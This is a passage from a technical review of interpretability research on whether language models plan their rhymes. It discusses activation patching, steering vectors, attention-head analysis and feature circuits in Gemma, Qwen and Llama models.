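| Llama-3 1B | 59% (49–68) | 2% (1–7) |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% (79–92) | 0% (0–4) |
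| Llama-3 8B | 79% (70–86) | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |

Patching the last word changed the rhyme in most couplets for all but the smallest models. Patching the line break did so only in Gemma-3-27B. The two percentages for that model add up to more than 100 because patching the last word also changes what the line break later copies from it.

Probe results differed most clearly from the effects of changing the models' computation in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Probes could predict the rhyme word from the line break in both models, but replacing everything the models had computed there almost never changed the rhyme. Gemma-3-12B also had a positive probe advantage, but its rhyme never switched in 100 attempts. A strong probe signal at the line break is therefore a poor guide to whether replacing the computation there will change the rhyme. Jung and colleagues found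 something similar with stories when they steered two models along a direction that a probe had learned. OLMo-3.1-32B shifted its mix of events as intended, but Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had performed best, showed no comparable effect in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

The near-zero rates at the line break are more informative for the larger models, which responded strongly to a patch at the last word. Qwen3-0.6B hardly responded even there, so its result is little evidence of where a more capable model keeps a rhyme. However, the original last word was still in place during every line-break patch, so a model that read both tokens but gave more weight to the last word could also score close to zero. The result shows that the line break cannot override the last word in these models, but not that they never read the line break.

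The families also split text differently. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat the comma and the line break as one token, while Gemma-3 has a separate token for each. This can't fully explain the effect in Gemma-3-27B, because the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way and showed no effect. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B at the comma, the rhyme almost never changed.

### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

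In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word works well in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break begins to work at about the same point, and at layer 33 it produces the new rhyme in 63% of couplets (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff. The rhyme depends on the state at the last word until about layer 30, and mostly on the state at the line break after that.

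Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have no such crossover. Ma and Rui describe the effect of patching the last word in these models as uniformly high across the layers. Strictly, the effect must disappear by the final layer, because that layer's output at one token is not used in the computation at any later token. Gemma-3-27B differs in that patching the line break becomes effective as the effect of patching the last word fades.

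To find out how the rhyme information reaches the line break, Ma and Rui first replaced the output of one attention head at a time in layers 27 to 45. No single replacement had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by the weight of their attention from the line break to the last word. Three heads had nearly all their attention on that word: head 4 in layer 30, with a weight of about 0.99, and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28, with about 0.97 and 0.95. The other two in the top five were head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28.

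Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Replacing the top five produced the new rhyme in 46% of couplets, and replacing up to ten did no better. Replacing the line break's whole hidden state at the best layer produced it in 63%. So these five heads account for nearly three-quarters of the effect, apparently by acting together.

The heads' outputs in this experiment come from a complete run on the "fear" prompt, so they may also reflect other differences between the two runs, including changes that had already reached the line break. To exclude these differences, Ma and Rui used two-stage path patching, which isolates the route from the last word through the chosen heads to the line break. First, they ran the "fright" prompt with only the state at the last word replaced by the one for "fear", and saved each head's output at the line break. Then they reran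 the "fright" prompt without this replacement and inserted the saved outputs for only the chosen heads.

With the same five heads, this produced the new rhyme in 57% of couplets, which is 90% of the 63% reference rate. The rate fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect, and neither did a control set that Ma and Rui selected using the comma. Replacing MLP outputs at the line break also had no effect, so attention carries the information there.

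The more selective test gave a higher figure than the simpler one, 57% against 46%, though it might be expected to give a lower one. With five prompt pairs, that difference is too uncertain to interpret, and the interval for the share of the effect that the five heads recover extends above 100%. The evidence that these heads matter is much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

The five heads carry the rhyme to the line break, but they may copy only the sound of "fright". Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme as a success, so it is unclear whether Gemma-3-27B stores whole candidate words at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, or only rhyme information.

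### Independent checks on the handoff

Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors. They averaged the hidden states of 100 prompts for each of ten rhyme sounds, subtracted one average from another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state at one token while the model wrote. Steering at Gemma-3-27B's line break produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions in layers 30 to 40. The effect of steering at the last word dropped near layer 30, as it had with patching. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering worked at the last word and had no detectable effect at the line break.

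The steering tests cover ten rhyme sounds, so the contrast among the three largest models is less likely to have come from an unusual choice of five prompts. The added vector was 1.5 times as large as the average natural difference, so the higher rates under steering don't make it a better measure of normal use.

Maar and colleagues had already found that steering at the line break works well in Gemma-3-27B. They found the same in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. So the claim that Gemma-3-27B alone uses the line break applies only to the 14 models in Ma and Rui's study.

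Maar and colleagues also ran a test that qualifies the idea of a handoff, blocking Gemma-3-27B's attention to the line break so that later tokens could not read it. The model still rhymed and still wrote second lines that led toward the rhyme, though those lines scored highest on leading toward the rhyme when nothing was blocked. Blocking attention to both the line break and the last word made it perform badly.

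Gemma-3-27B can therefore rhyme using the last word when the line break is unavailable, but when a line-break patch makes the two tokens conflict, the rhyme usually follows the line break. This redundancy is one reason to interpret the other models' near-zero rates carefully, since patching one token leaves the other source of the rhyme intact.

### Five pairs, fixed openings and an unexplained 7%

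The 100 completions behind each figure come from only five prompt pairs, with 20 versions of each couplet, and completions of the same couplet tend to resemble each other. Ma and Rui allow for this in the layer-by-layer results by resampling whole pairs, although intervals based on only five pairs are often still too narrow. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large enough to be credible despite the small sample. At layer 33, every pair responded to the line-break patch, at rates from 40% to 90%, whereas no other model exceeded 7% when Ma and Rui patched all layers. The small number of pairs leaves more doubt about the size of the effect and about whether the same five heads carry other rhymes.

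The patching controls are also incomplete. Ma and Rui replaced a hidden state with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the new rhyme almost never appeared. But they ran these controls at the last word, in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and not at the line break, where the unusual result occurred. This weakness is minor, because general disruption would be unlikely to make a model rhyme with "fear".

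More importantly, the prompts Ma and Rui list already contain the first three words of the second line, "and hoped that", and the model writes only the rest. Fixing these words prevents a patch at the line break from succeeding just by changing the next word. But the experiment also can't show whether a planned rhyme affects how the line begins, and the patched state has to influence the rhyme across fewer newly written words than in the Claude experiment. Ma and Rui did not measure whether the remaining words led up to the new rhyme, so their study provides no direct evidence of backward planning.

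Ma and Rui also patched the fixed words, and the new rhyme never appeared in any model. Although these words come after the line break, their hidden states do not carry the rhyme forward in a way that determines the ending. Later tokens apparently have to get the rhyme from the line break or the last word.

The 7% rates in three Qwen3 models also need explaining. The intervals for these models (0.6B, 4B and 14B) run from 3% to 14%, so Ma and Rui are wrong to write in their table caption that Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose line-break interval does not overlap zero. Their method gives any model with at least one success an interval with a lower bound above zero.

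The success rate with a patch should also be compared with the rate without one, rather than with zero, because some completions will rhyme with the second prompt's word by chance. A line that begins "She wandered home alone into the dark, and then she" could end in "light", which would count as a switch to "night". Ma and Rui don't report how often this happened without a patch. The intervals in the table also treat all 100 completions as independent, although seven successes could all have come from a single pair. When Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs for the layer-by-layer Qwen3 results, the upper limits were at most 21%. If one pair supplied all seven successes, the upper limit would be 21% and the lower limit would be zero.

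In Qwen3-0.6B, patching the last word gave the new rhyme only 1% of the time, so a plan at the line break is very unlikely. For the 4B and 14B models, the data are compatible with chance, but the line break could still influence a few couplets in a hundred. Running the same prompts without a patch would help determine whether it does. Even a true rate of 7% would be far closer to zero than to Gemma-3-27B's 67%.

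The only later patching test of the line break used a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin found that the model's line-break state varied with the last word, but patching it did not reliably change the rhyme. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another open-weight model as large as Gemma-3-27B, or on its successor, Gemma-4-31B. It is therefore unclear why the line break can redirect the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in Gemma-3-12B or in larger models from other families. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and does not show the effect.

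## Steering the rhyme with average activation differences

Ma and Rui supplied the first three words of each second line, so their patching test could not show whether a rhyme affects how the line begins. Maar and colleagues let models write the whole second line. They steered at a single token in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then measured how often the line ended in the new rhyme and whether its earlier words favoured that rhyme. They concluded that implicit planning, which happens in a model's activations rather than its written output, is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

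The method is far cheaper than tracing feature circuits because it needs no transcoder. The team's project page on Manifund, a research funding site, lists the computing cost of the experiments as $600 to $800.

### Building a vector for a rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten rhyme families (sets of words that rhyme), such as "-ing" and "-ight". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The team used 85 to compute steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing. If too many of a family's training lines ended in the same word, the team replaced them all with five lines ending in each of 17 words, because balanced sets gave better vectors.

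They steered from one rhyme family to another, using 20 ordered pairs of families. Each family is the original rhyme in two pairs and the target in two, so an easy rhyme can't inflate the overall results by being the target more often than the others.

The steering vector from family $A$ to family $B$ is the difference between two average hidden states, multiplied by a constant $m$:

$$s^{(l,i)}_{A\to B} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p\in P_B} x^{(l)}_i(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{p\in P_A} x^{(l)}_i(p)\right)$$

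Here $x^{(l)}_i(p)$ is the hidden state for prompt $p$ after layer $l$ at position $i$, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the two sets of training lines. The team set $m$ to 1.5. (The formula printed in the paper has sums without the divisions, but the text describes averages, and plain sums over 85 lines would make the vector 85 times as long.)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first depending on the rhyme and the second on the subject of the line. Two "-ing" lines have the states (4, 1) and (4, 3), which average (4, 2). Two "-ight" lines have the states (1, 3) and (1, 1), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the "-ing" average from the "-ight" average gives (−3, 0), where the second number is zero because both groups have the same average subject number. Multiplying by 1.5 gives a steering vector of (−4.5, 0). Adding this to a new "-ing" line at (4, 5) moves it to (−0.5, 5), which leaves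 the subject number unchanged and takes the rhyme number past the "-ight" average of 1.

A multiplier of 1 would have moved the line exactly to that average. Maar and colleagues found that 1 often works but 1.5 or 2 is more consistent. They suggest the extra length makes up for errors in estimating the direction.

They add the vector at only one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They don't steer any token in the second line, so the vector can affect words in the middle of that line only through attention. If they had steered at every token, the vector could have pushed each word toward the new rhyme directly, and a change in the middle words would be weak evidence of planning.

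For each model and pair of families, they tried every layer and both positions and used the combination that worked best. This is a reasonable way to test whether steering can work at all, but it may slightly overstate the typical effect, since the best of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

### Measuring the rhyme and the words before it

Each model wrote a second line 50 times for each of the 20 test lines in a family, which gave 1,000 couplets per condition. The steered rhyme rate is the share of steered couplets that end in a word from the target family. Maar and colleagues compare it with the share of unsteered couplets that rhyme normally.

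One test line is "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma2 9B continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered from "-ing" to "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two continuations differ from the third word on, four words before the rhyming word.

The regeneration test measures whether those middle words help. The team deletes the first line and the final word, then has the model write the last word again. For the steered line, the model receives only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which favours "light" much more than "Soaring above where true joy will" does. The regeneration rate is the share of lines whose new last word belongs to the right rhyme family.

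A model finishing an isolated line of verse will sometimes hit the right family by luck. Let $R(G \mid F)$ be how often regeneration produces a word from family $G$ when the model originally wrote the line to rhyme with family $F$. The regeneration rate and its chance baseline, averaged over the ten families, are then

$$\text{rate}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{F} R(F\mid F), \qquad \text{baseline}=\frac{1}{90}\sum_{F}\sum_{G\neq F} R(G\mid F)$$

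Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 lines written for "-ight" get another "-ight" word, while each of the other nine families appears 30 times on average. The rate for "-ight" is then 30%, against a baseline of 3%. The baseline accounts for how common some rhymes are in verse, but not for what the lines are about.

### Rhyme rates with and without steering

Bigger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, rhymed better than the base versions. Steering at the last word produced the target rhyme about as often as each model normally rhymed, except in the base versions of Gemma-3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. These two were the weakest rhymers, and steering worked substantially less often than they normally rhymed.

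Size is a poor predictor of rhyming ability across model families, though. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models and slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, which has about eight times as many parameters.

Regeneration rates were above chance in all 23 models, and the rates for steered lines were close to those for unsteered lines. In Gemma-3-27B, they were also close within individual rhyme families. So when steering changed the rhyme, the words before it usually supported the new rhyme about as well as the original words had supported the old one.

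Maar and colleagues also tested the simpler explanation that words in a rhyme family share their last token and steering merely swaps one token for another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens (72% in Gemma2, 67% in Gemma-3 and 51% in Llama and Qwen). Limiting the test to lines whose last word is a single token in every model hardly changed the results.

Weaker models needed many training lines for good steering vectors, but the most capable ones did well with a few, or even with a single pair. Ma and Rui preferred activation patching partly because their steering vectors took 1,000 training prompts. Large models may need far fewer, which weakens that argument.

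### What else could raise the regeneration rate

A high steered rhyme rate at the first line's last word is compatible with improvisation, because a model can attend to that word when it generates the rhyme. The regeneration rate is harder to explain this way. If the first line's sound affected only the second line's final word, the regeneration rate should fall to chance once that word is deleted, unless something else linked the middle words to the rhyme.

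Meaning could link the endings of the two lines even if the model isn't aiming for a rhyme. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to lead to a second line about stars or darkness, and a line about stars may well end in "bright". Steering has the same problem. Many "-ight" words concern light and dark, so the average difference between "-ight" and "-ing" lines probably captures some of that meaning as well as the sound. Adding this vector could make a model write about golden things, after which "light" is an obvious last word.

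Using many different words per family reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The problem should also be smaller for a family such as "-ip", since "ship", "lip" and "trip" share little meaning. A stricter test would combine the regeneration measure with Ma and Rui's prompts, which switch between words of similar meaning such as "fright" and "fear". If the middle words still favoured the new rhyme, meaning would be a much less likely explanation.

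The sound of the rhyme could also raise the regeneration rate even if the model never prepared for a particular ending. A model that attends to "light" throughout the second line might put "bright" in the middle of it, and a model that is later given "bright" on its own might repeat the sound at the end.

The measure also doesn't show how early the rhyme took effect. In "bathed in a golden light", the word "golden" may be almost entirely responsible for making "light" likely. A model that first takes the rhyme into account one word before the end could score as well as one that does so at the line break.

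Maar and colleagues have a separate set of measures for timing. They feed a finished, unsteered couplet through the model with and without steering and compare the predictions for the next token at each point in the second line. They record where the most probable token changes and where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions exceeds 1:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

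$P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities without and with steering. If only two words were possible and steering changed their probabilities from 90% and 10% to 10% and 90%, the divergence would be about 1.76 using natural logarithms. A change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80% would give 0.83, just under the threshold.

In one couplet by Gemma-3-27B, the second line begins with "Now". Steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changes the most probable next word from "it" to "all", so the end of the first line can affect the second line almost from its start. But "all" doesn't obviously lead toward an "-ight" rhyme. Regeneration shows that the words help reach the rhyme but not when they start to help, and the timing measures detect early changes whether or not they help.

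Bigger and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on the probability measures too, though size made much less difference to how early the first change occurred. Among couplets that rhymed reliably, an earlier change didn't necessarily produce better rhymes. Some models wrote a suitable rhyming word before the line's natural end.

These results are consistent with the rhyme often shaping the last few words and sometimes earlier ones too. Using another method, Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

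### Steering at the last word and at the line break

Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In those layers the hidden state at "wing" probably still represents mostly the word itself, so this result is as ambiguous as other effects at the last word.

Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, where it worked in the middle layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions. It changed the rhyme slightly less often than steering at the last word, but the measures for the middle words were similar. Qwen3 32B, though larger than both models, showed no comparable effect. Ma and Rui later traced how Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

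Maar and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine the line break. In Gemma2 9B, a feature at layer 20 is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after the first line of an "-ight" couplet. It is not active on the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. The team confirmed this pattern in a sample of 100 couplets. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on "-ight" words but not on the line break, which is consistent with the failure of line-break steering in that model.

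They then steered Gemma2 9B at the line break with the difference between this feature and one for words that rhyme with "deep". Given a first line ending in "softly weep", the model switched to an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples, with endings such as "the lonely, darkest night". The success rate applies only to this prompt, but a vector built in a different way also produced the effect, so line-break steering in this model doesn't depend on averaging activations.

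The model's state at the line break seems to determine the rhyme family more strongly than it determines the exact word. The team tried to steer the two Gemma models toward "light" or "night" after a first line ending in "quite tight". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Haiku to end its line with an injected word in 70% of cases.

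Maar and colleagues think that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The experiment can't establish this because they computed the vectors from only a handful of prompts. A poor estimate of the difference between "light" and "night" would also produce weak steering, even in a model that had already planned to use one of those words.

### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

The most direct evidence on how information about the rhyme reaches the middle of the line comes from the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B. Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break in layer 27 and looked for points in the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. The two attention heads that mattered most were head 3 in layer 30 (L30H3) and head 15 in layer 31 (L31H15).

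To test them, the team ran the model without steering but gave these two heads the outputs they had produced under steering. They made the replacement at the token where the two versions of the line were about to diverge. They then measured the logit difference, which is the score of the first token of the steered ending minus the score of the first token of the original ending. A positive value means that the model prefers the steered version. The share of the steering effect that the heads recover is

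$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For a first line ending in "reddish brick", the model's unsteered second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering toward "-ain" changes "every trick" to "sun and rain". After "enduring", the logit of "sun" minus that of "every" is −2.6 without steering, so "every" is about 13 times as likely as "sun". Steering raises the difference to 5.48. Patching the two heads alone raises it to 4.61, which makes "sun" about 100 times as likely as "every" and recovers 7.21 of the 8.08-point increase, or 89%.

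| Change of rhyme | Original ending | Steered ending | Logit difference: unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-ick" to "-ain" | "every trick" | "sun and rain" | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "-ain" to "-ick" | "in vain" | "quite sick" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "-ing" to "-ight" | "where … sing" | "bathed … light" | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
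| "-ight" to "-ing" | "day and the night" | "ages they sing" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In three of the four couplets, the two heads were enough to reverse the model's preference. In the other, they shifted the preference most of the way, but the model still favoured the original ending.

Both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the line break. They do so at every token of the second line, but they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually toward the end. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied rhyme information into predictions of particular words. Patching the MLP outputs instead of the heads recovered almost the whole effect of steering.

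This is better evidence of backward planning than the rhyme rates. The heads carry the rhyme to words such as "bathed", three words before "light", not just to the point where the rhyming word is due. The heads also help explain why steering the line break is not completely effective, since they attend to the unsteered last word at the same time.

The evidence comes from four couplets, and Maar and colleagues deliberately studied points where steering had a large effect. The percentages describe what happens at those points, so they don't measure how often Gemma2 9B prepares for its rhymes. The team also leaves open whether other models rely on so few heads.

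### Jacopin's repeat on three models

Jacopin repeated the steering protocol on three of the 23 models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering reduced the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%. Six couplets changed, all from rhyming to not rhyming, which implies a sample of 20. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time.

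In Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme rate instead rose by 20 percentage points with a multiplier of 1. This difference in direction remained when Jacopin matched the overall size of the change between models.

The length of the vector before scaling also varied, from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying it by 1.5 therefore produces a change 29 times as large in the Gemma model as in the smaller Llama. Jacopin argues that this confounds comparisons between models in the original study.

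The objection has some merit, but raw length isn't obviously the right scale either. A model whose hidden states contain larger numbers will also have larger differences between rhyme families. Using a multiplier of 1.5 for every model shifts each one's hidden states in proportion to its own average difference, which is a kind of normalisation. A fairer comparison might vary the multiplier for each model and report the results across the whole range.

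Jacopin also fixed the layer at about 80% of the model's depth and counted rhymes overall, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and counted rhymes with the target family. Last-word steering usually works in the lower layers, so steering that late may miss most of the effect. A fall in the overall rhyme rate could mean that the model switched to the target rhyme or that it stopped rhyming. The repeat shows that the method is sensitive to its settings, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the high target-rhyme rates in the original.

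An earlier attempt on Gemma 2 2B failed. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) computed average activation differences between rhyme groups and added them at the final token of the prompt, where the next word was the rhyme itself. Across 120 pairs of groups, seven strengths and three samples each, the target word never became the model's most probable next word. The same procedure worked for facts, where adding a vector from Germany to France, or the reverse, could switch the capital city the model predicted.

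The two tests have little in common, so this result may not contradict the 23-model result, though it appears to. Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and accepted any word in the target family. Jacopin steered when the model had almost finished the line and required one particular word to rank first, a measure he later calls the wrong one in the same paper. A vector could make "-ight" words much more likely and still fail that test every time.

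### Planning from 1 billion parameters

In the abstract of their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as "a universal mechanism" that starts at 1 billion parameters. They have good evidence that the end of the first line influences both the rhyme and the words leading up to it across the models they tested. But they did not separate how much of the regeneration rate comes from meaning and how much comes from the last word or two of the line, and whether the effect counts as planning in the smallest models depends largely on that split.

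The threshold also varies by family. In Ma and Rui's test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models followed a last-word patch far more often than Qwen3 1.7B did. When they patched one layer at a time, the method worked well in all three families only from about 3 billion parameters. Some of this reflects how badly small models rhyme, since a model that isn't rhyming at all can't follow a new rhyme. The base version of Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a bare prompt, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet.

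"Universal" is also too strong if it means that every model uses the same mechanism. Only two of the model sizes responded strongly to steering at the line break, and the team identified the heads that carry the rhyme in just one of those. Maar and colleagues acknowledge that the positions differ between models and that the evidence is weaker in small ones. For a model such as Gemma-3 1B, they have shown that changing the last word's hidden state changes the rhyme and that the model's second lines favour their rhymes more than chance would predict. They have not shown where or how early the model represents the ending it will write.

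## Feature circuits for couplets in Qwen-3 and Gemma-2-2B

Steering with average differences can change a rhyme without showing which parts of the model produced it. Two other studies traced the computation through the couplet by breaking it into sparse features. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line when they are well into the second. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot prompt from the Claude study and found no sign of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen call their result forward planning, and Nainani and colleagues call theirs improvisation, but the mechanisms they describe are much alike.

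### How often Qwen-3 rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines written by Qwen-3 32B on subjects such as friendship, weather and city life. They chose machine-written lines so that the models could not complete the couplets from memory. Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then wrote the second lines, generating the most probable token at each step. Hanna and Ameisen scored rhymes by looking up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and comparing the vowels and final consonants.

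The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of couplets, and the smaller models did worse. Many of the misses shared a vowel but not the final consonant, as "craze" and "page" do. When Hanna and Ameisen counted these near-rhymes, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate rose to about 80%.

The models had varying success rhyming with the first line "Two hearts entwined where vows take root". The 0.6B model continues with "And where the stars are born, they sing", which doesn't rhyme at all. The 8B model ends on "undo", which has the right vowel, and the 14B model writes "A love that grows in tender fruit".

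### From "stayed" to "laid"

For each model, Hanna and Ameisen took up to 100 couplets that rhymed and computed an attribution graph back from the rhyming word. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer. The review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that per-layer transcoders capture somewhat less of a model's computation than cross-layer transcoders, though the gap was not dramatic in the small models it compared.

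One graph explains how Qwen-3 14B completed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid":

1. At the end of the first line, some features represent the end of a line of poetry and others represent the sounds in "-ayed".
2. The model begins the second line with little sign of planning.
3. About halfway through, features for being near the end of a line become active.
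4. Attention heads now look back to the end of the first line and copy the "-ayed" information forward.
5. Sound features stay active in the second line until they lead the model to write "laid".
6. End-of-line features become active again, and the model finishes the line.

The fourth step depends on how attention heads weight tokens. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at every token it can read from, then draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match the query. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the near-end features shape the query and the end-of-line features shape the key, which would make the head read from the end of the first line when a rhyme is due.

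The rhyme features represent sounds, whereas the features at Claude 3.5 Haiku's line break represented whole words such as "rabbit" and "habit". Qwen-3 represents "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final "d", rather than with a single feature.

The graph cannot show why the heads look back, so Hanna and Ameisen changed the end-of-line and near-end features while the models wrote. They used couplets they had already graphed, so every couplet had rhymed before the change.

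| What they changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| End-of-line features × 5, from early in the second line | The model ended the line too soon |
| End-of-line features × −5, after a complete couplet | The model kept adding to the line |
| End-of-line features × −5, at the end of the first line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhymed, except in the 0.6B model |
| Near-end features × 5, from early in the second line | The rhyme came more than two tokens early, except in the 0.6B model |
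| Near-end features × −5, throughout the second line | Fewer than 20% of couplets rhymed, except in the 0.6B model |

When Hanna and Ameisen made a model represent the line as nearly over, it rhymed at once, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". These early rhymes are the best evidence that the model retrieves the sound on demand, because they show that the timing of the rhyme depends heavily on the model's representation of its position in the line. The model may still plan a particular word, but the circuit can produce the rhyme without such a plan.

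Multiplying many features by −5 over a whole line could stop a model from rhyming for unrelated reasons. Hanna and Ameisen checked some of the altered lines and found them still fluent. They also ran a narrower test on the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed the near-end features. Redirecting that attention to the start of the text also reduced rhyming, but less than suppressing the features did. So these heads carry part of the rhyme information, and other routes probably carry the rest.

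The circuit also helps explain the patching results for Qwen3 models. Ma and Rui could often change the rhyme by patching at the last word of the first line, but hardly ever by patching at the line break. If the heads read the sound directly from the end of the first line, a copy of it at the line break would make little difference.

### Replacing the old rhyme with a new one

Hanna and Ameisen needed an automatic way to identify sound features before they could test whether those features control the ending. They looked at the ten tokens that activated each feature most strongly. They counted it as a rhyme feature if all ten tokens were under five characters long, no single token made up more than half of them, and at least seven began with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. Most features that pass this test represent sounds, but the test misses many other sound features.

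They then picked a second couplet at random with a different rhyme. At the end of the original first line, they multiplied the activations of the old rhyme features by −3. They also switched on the new couplet's rhyme features at 7 times the level those features had reached in their own couplet. If the new features were inactive beforehand, the change to each layer's MLP output is

$$\Delta = -4\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}} a_i\,w_i \;+\; 7\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new}} b_j\,w_j$$

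Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the original activations, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the directions that the features write to. The first factor is −4 because the intervention changes $a_i$ to $-3a_i$, a difference of $-4a_i$. For example, it would change an "ai" feature's activation from 2 to −6.

With these changes, the 8B and 14B models wrote a second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if vowel-only rhymes count. Smaller models switched rhymes less often.

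Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 60% of couplets in which the 14B model normally rhymes. Although they intervened only on couplets that had rhymed, 60% seems a fairer ceiling for perfect steering than 100%, because a first line that suits its own rhyme may not suit a different one.

The 40% figure probably understates how much the end of the first line matters. The automatic search misses some rhyme features, so the intervention leaves in part of the old sound and omits part of the new one. When Ma and Rui replaced the whole hidden state at the last word, both models switched to the new rhyme more than half the time, though they used different prompts. But Hanna and Ameisen chose the factors of −3 and 7 by trial and error, and activations seven times their natural size may have effects that never occur in ordinary writing.

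Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the larger models plan forward, because a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line causes the rhyme at the end of the second. But as with other effects at the last word, the representation might equally stand for the sound of the word the model has just processed. The circuit makes this interpretation quite natural, since the attention heads fetch the sound from that word's position.

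### Whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it

The intervention also changed the middle of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before the two diverged. For comparison, they sampled tokens from the model without steering, which also makes lines diverge. In the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering altered the line no more than sampling did. In the 8B and 14B models, steering altered it more, even when the steered model always picked the most probable token.

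The larger models use something at the end of the first line before they reach the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen swapped the middle of the line to find out whether the new words prepare for the new rhyme.

If researchers steer a model from an "-ayed" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, a model that plans might write "Stars keep watch throughout the" and then "night". Without planning, it might write "Hope flickers where the shadows", as it would have anyway, and then have to find an "-ight" word that fits, such as "fight". (The "Stars" line and the "-ight" endings are invented for illustration.) Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original line and from the steered line, then had the model finish each one with and without steering.

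| Words before the rhyme | Steering during the last word | Rhyme counted | If the model plans backward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original line | Toward the new rhyme | New | Lower | Similar to the steered line |
| Steered line | Toward the new rhyme | New | Higher | Similar to the original line |
| Original line | None | Original | High | Nearly 100% |
| Steered line | None | Original | Low | Nearly 60% |

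The steered model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either set of words. If the models had planned, the first two results would have differed. The model would have chosen "Stars keep watch throughout the" to lead to an "-ight" word, so those words should have made one more likely.

The last two rows give little evidence for planning, even though the original rhyme became less common after the steered words. The figure of nearly 100% follows almost automatically from the design, because a model that always picks the most probable token will repeat its earlier choice when given the same words, and Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets in which that choice rhymed. The 60% is close to the 14B model's normal rhyme rate, so words written under steering toward a different rhyme seem to have suited the original rhyme about as well as the words of an average line do.

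The test could still miss a small contribution, because the steered features can supply the new rhyme by themselves. The couplets that rhymed at first may also have had easier first lines. If so, the 60% should be compared with a somewhat higher figure.

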